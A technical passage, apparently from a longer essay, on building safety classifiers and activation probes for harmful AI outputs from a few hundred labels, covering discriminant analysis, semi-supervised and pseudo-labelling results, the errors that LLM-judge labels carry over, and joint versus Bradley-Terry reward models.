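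None of these comparisons has as few as 500 labels or concerns harmful outputs. The probes that developers deploy are generally discriminative. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes for detecting misuse of Google's models, trained with cross-entropy, the logistic loss. The best probe outperformed language models prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It learns both how to weigh activations and how to combine scores from many tokens, so a generative counterpart would need to model whole sequences of activations.

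### A covariance that needs no labels

Discriminant analysis can use the unlabelled pool without guessing any labels. Let T be the total covariance of the activations, ignoring the labels, and let π be the share of harmful outputs. The average of the harmful class lies (1 − π)δ from the overall average, and that of the acceptable class lies πδ away on the other side. Weighting the squares of these by the class shares gives π(1 − π)² + (1 − π)π² = π(1 − π), so

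T = W + π(1 − π) δδᵀ,

where δδᵀ is the matrix of all products of two entries of δ. Now multiply T by the discriminant weights w = W⁻¹δ:

Tw = δ + π(1 − π) δ(δᵀW⁻¹δ) = [1 + π(1 − π)D²] δ, where D² = δᵀW⁻¹δ.

The expression in square brackets is a single number, so T⁻¹δ points in the same direction as W⁻¹δ. Sadeghi and Becker use the same identity to show how a probe's weights relate to the mean difference. The identity holds for any distribution with an invertible W, Gaussian or not. D is the distance between the class averages, measured in standard deviations along the discriminant direction.

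In two dimensions, suppose both activations have a variance of 1 within each class and a correlation of 0.8. Harmful outputs average 2 higher on the first activation and the same on the second, so δ = (2, 0). Then

W = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1] and W⁻¹δ = (2, −1.6) / 0.36 = (5.56, −4.44),

with a semicolon between the rows of the matrix. The second activation has a negative weight although it doesn't differ between the classes. It tracks variation that has nothing to do with harm, perhaps the topic, and subtracting it removes some of that variation from the first. This raises the distance between the classes from 2 standard deviations to 3.33, and with Gaussian classes the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.99.

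If 6% of outputs are harmful, π(1 − π) is 0.0564. Only the first entry of T differs from W, at 1 + 0.0564 × 4 = 1.23. The weights become

T⁻¹δ = (2, −1.6) / 0.586 = (3.42, −2.73).

Both weights shrink by the same factor, 1.63, so the outputs keep the same order. The developer needs labels only to estimate δ and to fit the slope and constant that turn scores into probabilities.

### 200 labels in 4,096 dimensions

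With 200 labels and 4,096 activations, W has no inverse. The 200 activation vectors, minus their class averages, span at most 198 directions. Labelled outputs in the same class don't vary in the other 3,898, so discriminant analysis would divide by zero there. Sadeghi and Becker note that as t shrinks, the weights (W + tI)⁻¹δ approach the part of δ outside those 198 directions. In that limit, the probe gives every labelled harmful output one score and every labelled acceptable output another, so it is perfect on the training data whether or not it has learned anything. Logistic regression can also separate the classes perfectly here, so it needs a penalty too.

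The estimated covariance matrix can still be inaccurate when there are more examples than dimensions. Bhandari and colleagues calculate that if the activations were uncorrelated and all the true variances were 1, the variances estimated from 20,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions would range from 0.37 to 1.94 across directions. Inverting the matrix gives the most weight to the directions whose variance is underestimated. When they moved from 20,000 examples to the full training set, the test AUROC of discriminant analysis rose from 0.557 to 0.610 for Llama and from 0.599 to 0.632 for Qwen.

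One remedy is *shrinkage*, which mixes the estimated covariance with a simpler matrix. In the version that Bhandari and colleagues used, full shrinkage removes all the correlations, which gives naive Bayes. A standard formula sets the amount of shrinkage by comparing the sampling noise with the structure in the data. With hundreds of examples per dimension, the formula gave almost no shrinkage, but a developer with 200 labels would need much more shrinkage.

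The pool's 500,000 outputs give a good estimate of T, but using it is a weaker remedy than it seems, because the identity requires the exact δ and 200 labels give a noisy one. If we rescale the activations so that W is the identity matrix, T has a variance of 1 in every direction except along δ, where it has 1 + π(1 − π)D². Multiplying the estimate of δ by T⁻¹ divides the true signal by that factor but leaves the noise in the other 4,095 directions unchanged. With an exact δ there is no noise, so the multiplication changes only the length of the weight vector.

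This doesn't happen if T is computed from the labelled outputs and there are enough of them to invert it. T then contains the same noisy δ that it multiplies, so the identity holds exactly within the sample.

The table shows how much this matters for equally common Gaussian classes with D = 4, where the best possible AUROC is 0.998. The middle two columns use an approximation from *The Peaking Phenomenon in Semi-supervised Learning* (Krijthe and Loog, 2016), and the last column extends it to the case where T is known exactly.

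| Labels, half from each class | W known exactly | W estimated from the labels | T known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.87 | No inverse | 0.60 |
| 500 | 0.95 | No inverse | 0.65 |
| 5,000 | 0.995 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 20,000 | 0.997 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

If the activations were uncorrelated with equal variances, the mean difference would match the column for a known W. With 200 labels, using a perfect T would lower its AUROC from 0.87 to 0.60. Real activations are strongly correlated, so the mean difference usually does worse than the column for a known W suggests. *How Language Models Choose Sides* reports a score of 0.97 for discriminant analysis with 5,000 examples and almost no regularisation. This is surprising given the row for 5,000 labels, because such a score would be hard to achieve on new data unless the classes are very far apart.

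Krijthe and Loog found the same problem in simulations. With an unlimited pool, plugging in T often helped when the classes were close together, but it was typically worse than ignoring the pool when they were far apart. They also ran tests on eight benchmark datasets, with half as many labels as dimensions. On most of them, adding unlabelled data seemed unlikely ever to beat using the labels alone.

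A medium-sized pool of unlabelled examples can be worse than a large one. The error peaks when the number of labelled and unlabelled examples together is close to the number of dimensions, because some of the estimated variances are then almost zero. *Robust Semi-supervised Least Squares Classification by Implicit Constraints* (2015) found this peak with ten labelled examples. A developer with 200 labels and 4,096 activations would reach it by adding about 3,900 unlabelled outputs.

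When harmful outputs are rare, they contribute less to T, so the signal shrinks less. If 6% of the pool is harmful and D is 4, it shrinks by a factor of 1.9 instead of 5. T is then close to the covariance of acceptable outputs, which some one-class detectors also model. Their rarity also makes the estimate of δ much noisier, however, because it depends on the average of only 30 harmful outputs. By the same approximation, 30 harmful and 470 acceptable labels give an AUROC of 0.81 with W known and 0.69 with T known.

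### Fewer directions

A safer way to use the pool is to reduce the number of dimensions first. The developer can find the 64 directions in which the unlabelled activations vary most and fit the probe only to those. If the classes were still 4 standard deviations apart, the same 500 labels and a known T would give an AUROC of 0.99. If the reduction halved that distance, the AUROC would still be 0.85.

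How much signal remains after reducing the activations to fewer directions depends on the data. Bhandari and colleagues tested this on Gemma's 2,304 activations, using a small neural network as the probe. Keeping 64 directions preserved 85% of the above-chance AUROC on new questions from the same dataset, and keeping 16 preserved 72%. The probe hadn't been trained on PopQA, a dataset of questions about obscure subjects, and there 64 directions preserved only 56%. Lee and colleagues found that the mean difference accounted for less than 3% of the total variance. In one of their comparisons, choosing directions by variance scored 0.795 and using the labels scored 0.926, but in another the gap was only about 0.01.

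The pool alone can't reliably supply the harm direction. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested methods that try to tell true statements from false ones without labels for the task. Some of these fit probes to pairs of contradictory prompts, for example by taking the direction in which the pairs differ most. On a set of political statements, most methods found the speaker's leaning even when the prompt asked whether the statement was true. Similarly, the classes of the earlier mixture model came to represent topic instead of harm.

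Because malicious commands are rare in practice, Canavan and colleagues also tested unlabelled training sets of computer commands in which the share of safe examples was 50%, 99% or 100%. No method performed reliably under this kind of imbalance.

### Plugging the pool into a regression

Statisticians have studied the same problem in linear regression, and their results apply to probes. If we code harmful as 1 and acceptable as 0 and fit a linear regression by least squares, the weights are T⁻¹ times the covariance between the activations and the label. That covariance is π(1 − π)δ, so the weights point in the discriminant direction.

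Plugging the pool's covariance into least squares can introduce error even with one feature and no noise. Suppose y = 2x exactly, and the average of x² is 1 in the pool but 1.2 in the labelled inputs. The average of xy in the labelled inputs is then 2.4. Least squares divides this by 1.2 and gets the correct slope of 2. Dividing by the pool's more accurate average gives 2.4, because the sampling error in the numerator is no longer cancelled by the same error in the denominator.

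Yuval and Rosset (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Empirical Risk Minimization*, worked out the size of this effect when the linear model is correct, the inputs are Gaussian and the pool is unlimited. Let γ = n/m be the number of features divided by the number of labels, σ² the variance of the noise and τ² the variance of the signal. In large samples, the excess squared errors are

γσ²/(1 − γ) for least squares and γσ² + γτ² for the plug-in method.

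The pool reduces the part of the error that comes from label noise, but adds a part that depends on which inputs happened to be labeled. With 64 features and 500 labels, γ is 0.128. The table gives the errors in units of the signal variance.

| Noise variance divided by signal variance | Least squares | Plug-in | Always predicting the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 6.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
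| 10 | 1.47 | 1.41 | 1 |

The plug-in method beats least squares only when the noise is so strong that ignoring the features would work even better. Yuval and Rosset call this the Sandwich phenomenon, because the plug-in method's error always lies between the error of least squares and the error from ignoring the features.

Whether the plug-in method does better depends on the distribution of the inputs. In simulations with 25 features and 50 labels, it could beat both alternatives when the inputs were uniformly distributed, but could lose to both when they had heavy tails. Yuval and Rosset therefore suggest a test for deciding whether to use the pool. The developer draws many artificial labelled sets from the pool, calculates how noisy the labels would have to be for the plug-in method to do better, and compares this with an estimate of the actual noise. Their analysis requires more labels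 than features, so it doesn't cover a classifier with 4,096 activations and 500 labels.

### When the linear model is wrong

*Semi-Supervised linear regression* (Azriel, Brown et al., 2016) gives a way to use the unlabelled pool that, with enough labels, never does worse than least squares. It helps only when the true relationship isn't linear. The earlier results, in which a wrong model made unlabelled data risky, don't apply here because the method assumes no model of the inputs. It estimates the best linear fit, whatever the true relationship is.

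If the true relationship is a straight line, its slope is the same everywhere, so it doesn't matter which inputs are labelled. If the relationship is curved, the best-fitting line depends on how common each input is, and a labelled sample with too many inputs from the steep part gives too steep a line. The pool shows how common those inputs really are, so it can be used to correct the slope.

Suppose a single activation x has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and an output is harmful exactly when x is above 1.5, so 6.7% of outputs are harmful. The slope of the best line is the average of xy, or 0.13. The plug-in method estimates this slope by averaging xy over the labelled outputs. Azriel and colleagues instead regress xy on x and x² − 1. We know from the pool that x and x² − 1 both average zero across all outputs, so the intercept of this regression estimates the slope. If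 the labelled sample has too many large values of x, the regression corrects for them.

| Estimate of the slope | Variance, multiplied by m | Labels needed to match least squares with 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.244 | 883 |
| Least squares | 0.138 | 500 |
| Azriel and colleagues | 0.088 | 316 |

In general, the variance of their estimate is A + λB, where λ is the labelled share of all examples, while the variance of least squares is A + B. In the running case λ is 0.001, so the developer gets 99.9% of the possible gain, and a larger pool would add almost nothing. The method has no advantage if the curved part of the relationship is uncorrelated with both x² and x³, because B is then zero. But a label that is always 0 or 1 can't follow a sloping line exactly over an unlimited range, so with a probe there will usually be some curvature for the method to use.

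These are large-sample results. With several features, the method runs a separate regression for each weight, with n + 1 extra coefficients. For 64 features that means 65 coefficients, which 500 labels are enough to estimate, though noisily. With 4,096 activations, the method is impossible without reducing the dimensions first. *Semi-supervised linear regression* (2023), a later work with almost the same title, points out that a non-linear model will predict better than any line if the relationship is curved, so a better estimate of the best line may also be the wrong goal.

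In *Efficient and Adaptive Linear Regression in Semi-Supervised Settings* (2017), Chakrabortty and Cai fit a flexible model to the labelled examples, use it to predict the missing labels in the unlabelled pool, and fit a linear model to those predictions. Azriel and colleagues note that this gives the lowest possible variance if the flexible model converges to the true relationship, but that such a model is hard to fit with few labels when that relationship is complicated. A developer could have an AI judge predict the labels instead, but the probe would inherit the judge's bias.

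## Experiments with safety classifiers trained on few labels

A discriminative classifier can learn from unlabelled examples if the classifier itself or a stronger language model guesses their labels. Dinută and colleagues tested self-generated labels for classifying harmful prompts and responses, and knew of no earlier study of semi-supervised learning for this task. Developers of large safety classifiers more often use a language model to label the examples.

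### Pseudo-labels and consistency

FixMatch, the simplest of the three methods that Dinută and colleagues tested, makes two altered copies of each unlabelled output, one slightly altered and one heavily altered. In each round of training:

1. The classifier predicts the label of the slightly altered copy.
2. If its confidence is above a threshold, the predicted label becomes the output's *pseudo-label*. Otherwise the output has no effect in this round.
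3. Training moves the prediction for the heavily altered copy towards the pseudo-label.

The loss is the usual log-loss on the labelled outputs, plus a weight times

average over unlabelled outputs of [confident] · (−log p(pseudo-label | heavily altered copy)),

where [confident] is 1 if the confidence is above the threshold and 0 if not. Suppose the threshold is 95%. If the classifier gives the slightly altered copy a 97% probability of harm and the heavily altered one 70%, the output adds −log 0.70 = 0.36 to the average. An output with a confidence of 80% adds nothing.

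Step 3 is called consistency training because it trains the classifier to give a text and its paraphrase the same label. A confident mistake can become a training label, which makes the classifier more confident in the mistake. MarginMatch tries to prevent this by also averaging the classifier's margin for the pseudo-label over earlier rounds and ignoring outputs whose average is too low. MultiMatch gives the network three output layers and trains each on pseudo-labels from the other two. A pseudo-label gets full weight if both of those layers are reliable and agree, and a separate weight if only one is reliable.

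All three methods are discriminative, and they also assume that paraphrasing an output doesn't change its label and that a form of the cluster assumption holds. An improvement would therefore show that unlabelled outputs are useful, but not that a joint model is useful.

### Results with 200 and 2,000 labels

Dinută and colleagues started from DeBERTa, a pretrained encoder with about 180 million parameters. For response classification, they used 34,038 prompt-response pairs from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset. They hid all but 200 or 2,000 of the labels, and half of the pairs that remained labelled were harmful. They averaged the F1 scores for the harmful class over three random seeds.

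They made the heavily altered copies either by backtranslation, which translates a text into Russian, German, French or Romanian and back into English, or by asking uncensored language models to replace the words that carried the harmful meaning with others that kept the same intent. Combining three semi-supervised methods with two kinds of copy gave six versions to compare with training on the labels alone.

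| Labels | Test set | F1, labels only | F1, six semi-supervised versions | Versions that beat labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | WildGuard | 0.586 | 0.588 to 0.611 | 6 |
| 200 | XSTest | 0.560 | 0.469 to 0.630 | 4 |
| 200 | Aegis 2.0 | 0.566 | 0.505 to 0.640 | 2 |
| 2,000 | WildGuard | 0.689 | 0.686 to 0.709 | 5 |
| 2,000 | XSTest | 0.641 | 0.533 to 0.672 | 1 |
| 2,000 | Aegis 2.0 | 0.632 | 0.515 to 0.683 | 3 |

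Training on all 34,000 labels gave an F1 of 0.721 on the WildGuard test set. With 200 labels, F1 was 0.135 lower, and adding the pool of 34,000 unlabelled responses raised it by at most 0.025. With 2,000 labels, F1 was 0.032 lower than with all the labels, and the pool raised it by up to 0.020. Going from 200 to 2,000 labels without the pool raised F1 by much more, 0.103. If F1 rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of labels over that range, the best result with 200 labels and the pool is about what 350 labels would give alone, so the pool had about the same effect there as 150 extra labels.

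The gains were somewhat larger for prompts. With 200 labels, the best version raised F1 on WildGuard from 0.748 to 0.795.

On the two test sets that didn't come from WildGuard, the semi-supervised versions beat ordinary training in only 10 of 24 comparisons. The best version also changed with the number of labels. FixMatch with backtranslation had the highest score on both sets at 200 labels, but at 2,000 labels it scored 0.550 on XSTest, well below the 0.641 from training on labels alone. A developer with 200 labels would have had trouble predicting which version to use. Dinută and colleagues say that semi-supervised training wins on most benchmarks, which is true if one picks the best version for each benchmark after seeing the test scores. They suggest that unlabelled data from more varied sources would improve generalisation.

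Some of the variation is probably noise. The article gives averages over the three seeds but not the spread between them, and there are only 446 XSTest responses, with 78 in the smaller class.

### How WildGuardMix differs from a developer's pool

A developer's outputs would probably make a less helpful pool of unlabelled data than WildGuardMix. Rao, Han and colleagues built that dataset by giving each synthetic prompt to several language models with an instruction to refuse or to comply (*WildGuard*, 2024). They then used GPT-4 to label the responses and recategorised those that didn't match the intended label. Whether a response to a harmful prompt complied or refused therefore depended on an instruction given before the model wrote it. This is closer to the case where the label causes the text, in which unlabelled data should help most.

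Pseudo-labels of "harmful" are also less reliable when harmful outputs are rare. Suppose a classifier confidently flags 80% of harmful outputs and 5% of acceptable ones. In a pool of 500,000 outputs with equal classes, it flags 200,000 correctly and 12,500 incorrectly. If 6% of the pool is harmful, it flags 24,000 correctly and 23,500 incorrectly, so almost half of the "harmful" outputs it trains on are acceptable. Averaging past margins wouldn't help much if the classifier makes the same mistakes in every round.

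Dinută and colleagues also set aside 3,784 labelled pairs for validation. A developer with 200 labels has no comparable validation set for choosing a confidence threshold or deciding when to stop training.

The hidden labels also weren't really human labels, because nearly all the response labels in the WildGuardMix training data depend on GPT-4. In an audit of 500 items, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human annotators on 92% of prompts but only 82% of responses. Three human annotators labeled each test item. So the score of 0.721 "with all the labels" comes from a classifier trained on model-written labels and tested on human ones.

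### A stronger model labels the pool

*LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification* (Ativo, Tran and colleagues, 2026) compared self-generated pseudo-labels with labels from GPT-4o. The task was to sort tweets about ten disasters into eight to ten categories, such as injuries, damage and requests for help. Each disaster had between about 1,100 and 6,500 unlabelled tweets. The classifier was BERTweet, an encoder pretrained on tweets. The table gives F1 averaged over categories and disasters.

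| Training | 5 labels per class | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.423 | 0.517 | 0.563 | 0.606 |
| Self-training | 0.448 | 0.548 | 0.625 | 0.655 |
| Co-training with GPT-4o's labels | 0.608 | 0.619 | 0.631 | 0.645 |

In the co-training method, two classifiers learn from each other's predictions and from GPT-4o's labels. When Ativo and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's labels with those of a classifier trained on five labels per class, F1 fell from 0.608 to 0.396, which is worse than not using the unlabeled examples at all. With so few labels, almost all the benefit came from GPT-4o.

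That benefit soon levelled off. Going from 5 to 50 human labels per class raised the co-trained classifier's score by 0.037 and self-training's by 0.207, which put self-training ahead by only 0.010. Fifty labels per class is between 364 and 500 labels in total, close to the developer's 500. GPT-4o scored 0.641 on the test tweets without any labelled examples, so the co-trained classifier ended up about as good as its labeller. BERTweet trained on all the human labels reached 0.678.

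GPT-4o's labels did improve calibration. With 50 labels per class, the calibration error was 0.108 for co-training, 0.165 for self-training and 0.256 for training on those labels alone. GPT-4o's labels cost an estimated $12 per disaster, or about 0.3 cents per tweet.

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result for model-written labels, on a task closer to safety classification. They collected German TikTok comments that mention immigration and trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants. GPT-5.2 labelled about 26,000 comments for $28, while crowdworkers labelled 3,800 for $316. Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels did considerably better on a human-labelled test set. However, each human training label came from a single crowdworker, and the crowdworkers agreed with one another only moderately, so the result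 might be different with labels from careful experts.

Hakimi and colleagues also tried to get more from 500 labels by choosing which comments to label. Choosing the comments with the least certain predictions, or a varied set, was not reliably better than choosing at random. But they had already filtered the pool by topic, so more than a fifth of it was hostile. Choosing what to label could be more useful when only 1% of outputs are harmful.

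Labelling every item with a large model can still be expensive at very large scale. Fuxman, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, grouped similar ads into clusters, had a language model review one ad per cluster, and applied its verdict to the rest of the cluster. Together with filtering and removing duplicates, clustering cut the number of reviews by a factor of more than 1,000 while finding twice as many violations as an older model. This method relies on the cluster assumption more directly than FixMatch does, because one wrong verdict affects a whole cluster.

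### Safety classifiers built on model-written labels

Rao and colleagues used WildGuardMix to train WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters. On responses in the WildGuard test set, its F1 was 0.754, compared with 0.773 for GPT-4. On responses to adversarial prompts, which disguise a harmful request, WildGuard scored 0.684 and GPT-4 scored 0.736. But WildGuard did better than GPT-4 on XSTest, scoring 0.947 to GPT-4's 0.913, so a classifier can outperform the model that labelled its training data.

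Later safety classifiers were trained on much larger datasets. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes 1.19 million training examples, including responses from base models (models without safety training), because ordinary chat models rarely wrote anything unsafe. A developer whose pool contains only the outputs of a well-behaved model would also lack unsafe examples. Even the smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, reached 0.773 on WildGuard responses when it treated controversial ones as safe. For *DT-Guard* (2026), the language model GLM-5.1 labelled about 812,000 examples, with voting and expert checks to catch errors. These classifiers score much higher than DeBERTa did with 200 labels, but they also start from different pretrained models, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the labels.

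In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) show more clearly how a labeller's errors carry over to classifiers trained on its labels. They used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, to label about 97,000 prompts and trained much smaller classifiers on those labels. They tested Llama Guard and the smaller classifiers on 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones, with labels that didn't come from Llama Guard.

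| Classifier | Parameters | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (the labeller) | 8 billion | 73.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 70.8% | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 77.1% | 10.3% |

All three classifiers let through about a quarter of the harmful prompts. Llama Guard and the Qwen student did poorly on sensitive information, harmful advice and non-violent crime, with F1 scores of about 0.4 in each category. Cruz Filho and colleagues think the category definitions caused the low scores. If so, better labels based on the same definitions might not help.

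The labels also contained errors. Llama Guard often failed to mark personal information in a synthetic dataset where every text contained some, and it marked as safe some prompts from collections made up entirely of harmful requests. Correcting these labels made no clear difference to the scores. Adding 22,332 more prompts labelled by Llama Guard made no clear difference either, raising F1 from 0.422 to 0.427 but increasing the share of harmless prompts flagged from 16.7% to 19.3%. Both tests used one random seed and a very small network, and the extra prompts came from different sources, so the results are only weak evidence about the value of more data.

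### Why a larger pool doesn't remove the labeller's errors

Suppose an AI judge flags a share s of harmful outputs and a share f of acceptable ones. If p(x) is the true probability that output x is harmful, the judge flags outputs like x with probability

q(x) = s·p(x) + f·(1 − p(x)) = f + (s − f)·p(x).

A classifier trained on the judge's labels estimates q, not p, and more labels from the judge bring it closer to q.

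If s and f are the same for every kind of output, the labeller's errors are easy to correct for. As long as s is larger than f, q rises with p, so the classifier still ranks the outputs correctly and only its threshold is wrong. With s = 0.8 and f = 0.05, an output with a 50% probability of harm has q = 42.5%. The developer can estimate s and f from the human labels and use them to convert the classifier's scores from q back to p. Training on a large pool averages out this kind of random error, which is one way a student can be more accurate than its labeller.

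A judge that gets one kind of output wrong is a harder case. Suppose 20% of harmful outputs give dangerous medication doses and the judge passes all of them. For these outputs, q is zero whatever p is. With an unlimited pool, the classifier learns to pass them too, so it can catch at most 80% of harmful outputs. In the terms used for naive Bayes, the judge's mistakes add approximation error, and a larger pool reduces only estimation error. This would explain why GPT-4o's labels helped so much at 5 labels per class but no longer gave the best result at 50.

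Prompt wording can cause systematic differences of this kind. GPT-5.2 marked 21.8% of a pool of comments as hostile when Hakimi and colleagues asked whether each comment referred to immigrants and then whether it portrayed them negatively, but 30.2% when they asked for a single overall judgement. Model-written labels beat human ones only when the model answered the same two questions as the crowdworkers. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) cites similar evidence from Baumann and colleagues that the choice of model and prompt introduces systematic and random errors.

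They can also come from a difference in guidelines. Counting Qwen3Guard's "controversial" category as unsafe instead of safe lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 from 0.828 to 0.689 on the ToxicChat prompts but raised it from 0.760 to 0.914 on the Aegis prompts. The judge's labels can therefore fit one company's standards better than another's, and the human labels tie the classifier to the developer's own standards.

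In the medication example, the 500 human labels would show that the judge misses some harmful outputs, but would give only a rough estimate of what share it misses. They include 30 harmful outputs, about six of which give medication doses. If the judge misses those six, the 95% confidence interval for the share of harmful outputs it misses runs from 8% to 39%. A developer who reads the six can see what they have in common and change the judge's prompt.

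Another option is to train a model to predict the judge's mistakes. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) uses human labels to train a validator that estimates whether a language model's label is wrong. People review the cases it flags, which focuses human labeling where the judge is most likely to be wrong. However, the validator can only learn about the kinds of mistakes that appear in its training data.

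### Joint and discriminative training on the same safety labels

No published study appears to train both a joint model and a discriminative one on the same few hundred labeled AI outputs. The closest direct comparisons use human-written text.

In an experiment by Li and colleagues on toxic online comments, the label-first classifier reached 61.4% accuracy on its worst group, about 26 points more than its discriminative counterpart. The dataset comes from *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark that tests, among other things, whether mentions of demographic groups affect toxicity classifiers. Li and colleagues used the full training set, so the result is not direct evidence about training on few labels.

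The gain was also much smaller against stronger discriminative classifiers. A standard encoder reached 53.3% on the worst group, and one trained with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments reached 58.1%. Both had an overall accuracy of about 90%, compared with 79.8% for the generative classifier. A developer could get most of the benefit by rebalancing the classes, with little loss of overall accuracy.

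Li and colleagues tested small samples in a simulation with 1,026 features. One feature identified the class almost perfectly, another was a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the rest were noise. Linear discriminant analysis gave the shortcut almost no weight with as few as 16 examples, whereas unregularised logistic regression relied on it until it had thousands of examples. But when they made the reliable feature four times as noisy, logistic regression did better overall and on the examples where the shortcut was wrong. Probably no single feature identifies harm in AI outputs as reliably as the one in the first version of the simulation identified the class.

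The other comparison, by Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, included hate speech in tweets and favoured the larger generative networks when labels were few. But those networks all started from random weights, while DeBERTa and every other neural safety classifier that did well in this section's experiments started from a pretrained model.

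## Joint models for reward learning from preferences

A safety label describes one output, whereas a preference label records which of two outputs a rater chose. A joint model for reward learning therefore has to describe what chosen and rejected outputs look like. It also matters whether the unlabelled pool consists of single outputs or of pairs that answer the same prompt.

### The Bradley-Terry model and its generative partner

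The Bradley-Terry model gives each output a score r, called the reward, and sets

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^−s)

is the logistic function. If a scores 2 and b scores 1, raters should choose a 73% of the time. Developers usually fit r by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This is discriminative training, because the loss takes both outputs as given and concerns only the choice between them. If r is a weighted sum of features, the fit is a logistic regression on the differences between the two outputs' features.

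For the generative partner, suppose that chosen outputs follow a density g₊, that rejected outputs independently follow a density g₋, and that each pair appears in random order. A pair (a, b) can then arise in two ways. Either a is the chosen output, with density g₊(a)g₋(b), or b is, with density g₊(b)g₋(a). By Bayes' rule,

P(a chosen | a, b) = g₊(a)g₋(b) / [g₊(a)g₋(b) + g₊(b)g₋(a)].

Dividing the top and bottom by g₊(a)g₋(b) turns this into σ(r(a) − r(b)) with

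r = log(g₊/g₋).

This is exactly the Bradley-Terry form. The joint fit estimates g₊ and g₋ and takes the log of their ratio, while the discriminative fit adjusts r directly. Suppose 65% of chosen outputs and 35% of rejected ones cite a source. Citing a source then has a reward of log(0.65/0.35) = 0.62, and not citing one has a reward of −0.62. The difference is 1.24, so the joint model predicts that raters choose an output with a source over one without 78% of the time.

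Suppose the features are continuous, and g₊ and g₋ are Gaussian with the same covariance W and means that differ by δ. Then r is a weighted sum of the features with weights W⁻¹δ, plus a constant that cancels in every comparison. The developer can compute r from the two means and the covariance matrix. This is linear discriminant analysis with "chosen" and "rejected" as the classes.

These classes are always the same size, so 500 comparisons give 500 examples of each, but this doesn't solve the problem of rare harmful outputs. If 6% of outputs are harmful and the two outputs in a pair are independent, only about 56 of 500 random pairs contrast a harmful output with an acceptable one. Two outputs to the same prompt tend to be both harmful or both harmless, which lowers the number further.

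### Where independence fails

The rater's choice makes the chosen and rejected outputs dependent even in the simplest case. Suppose half of all outputs cite a source, and raters choose the output with a source in 80% of the pairs where only one has it. If the chosen output has no source, the rejected one probably lacks a source too. These assumptions produce the shares of 65% and 35% in the example above, but the joint model predicted 78% instead of 80%. If raters always chose the output with a source, it would predict 90% instead of 100%. The ranking is still right, so this error alone would do little harm.

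A shared prompt can do more. Two answers to a request for an essay are both long, and two answers to a yes/no question are both short. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, analyse a Gaussian model of this. Let C be the midpoint of the two outputs' features, with mean zero and covariance Σc, and let D be the chosen output's features minus the rejected one's, with mean s and covariance Σd. C and D are independent. The best weights are then proportional to

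Σd⁻¹s for comparing two outputs, and (4Σc + Σd)⁻¹s for judging one output alone.

Discriminant analysis on single outputs finds the weights for judging one output alone, because the covariance within each class is Σc + Σd/4. The two sets of weights agree if chosen and rejected outputs really are independent, since Σd then equals 4Σc. In one of the paper's settings they don't agree. Two features matter equally to the rater, so s = (1, 1) and Σd is the identity matrix, but the midpoint has a variance of 9 on one feature and 1 on the other. The feature with the large variance could be length. The formulas give these accuracies:

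| Weights | Finding the chosen output in a pair | Classifying one output as chosen or rejected |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), from differences | 92% | 62% |
| (0.14, 1), from single outputs | 87% | 68% |

Modelling single outputs leads the classifier to give length less weight, because length varies so much between prompts. That variation cancels within a pair of outputs for the same prompt, where length is as informative as the other feature.

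A developer can keep a joint fit and avoid this error by modelling the difference D instead of the outputs. Since the pairs appear in random order, the observed differences form two equally common Gaussian classes centred on s and −s. Efron's result for discriminant analysis should then roughly apply, reducing the number of labels needed by a constant factor. Unlabelled pairs can help estimate the covariance, although combining a precise covariance with a noisy estimate of s can make the fit worse, as it did for probes. Unlabelled single outputs don't help with this fit. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of these joint fits with the usual Bradley-Terry fit on a few hundred human preferences.

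Disagreement between raters is a problem for both methods. Suppose three equal groups of raters rank three outputs as a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b. Two-thirds of raters then prefer a to b, two-thirds prefer b to c, and two-thirds prefer c to a. No reward function can match these preferences, because it would need r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a). Both methods would give the three outputs equal scores, however many labels the developer collected.

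### Likelihood ratios as rewards

Some developers already use a reward that resembles log(g₊/g₋). Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. It relies on an *implicit reward*,

r(a) = β log[π(a)/π_ref(a)],

where π(a) is the probability that the model in training gives output a for the prompt, π_ref(a) is the probability under a frozen reference model, usually the starting model, and β is a fixed scale.

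DPO puts the implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry loss and adjusts π until the ratios of its probabilities to the reference model's predict the raters' choices. A joint fit would also compare two models' probabilities, but it would train one copy of the model on chosen outputs and the other on rejected ones. DPO's reference model is not specifically a model of rejected outputs, so DPO is not a joint fit.

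The implicit form of the reward does not restrict which preferences it can represent. For any reward r, the distribution proportional to π_ref(a)·exp(r(a)/β) has r as its implicit reward, up to a per-prompt constant that cancels when comparing responses to the same prompt. So if implicit rewards predict choices badly, the cause must be how they generalise from limited data.

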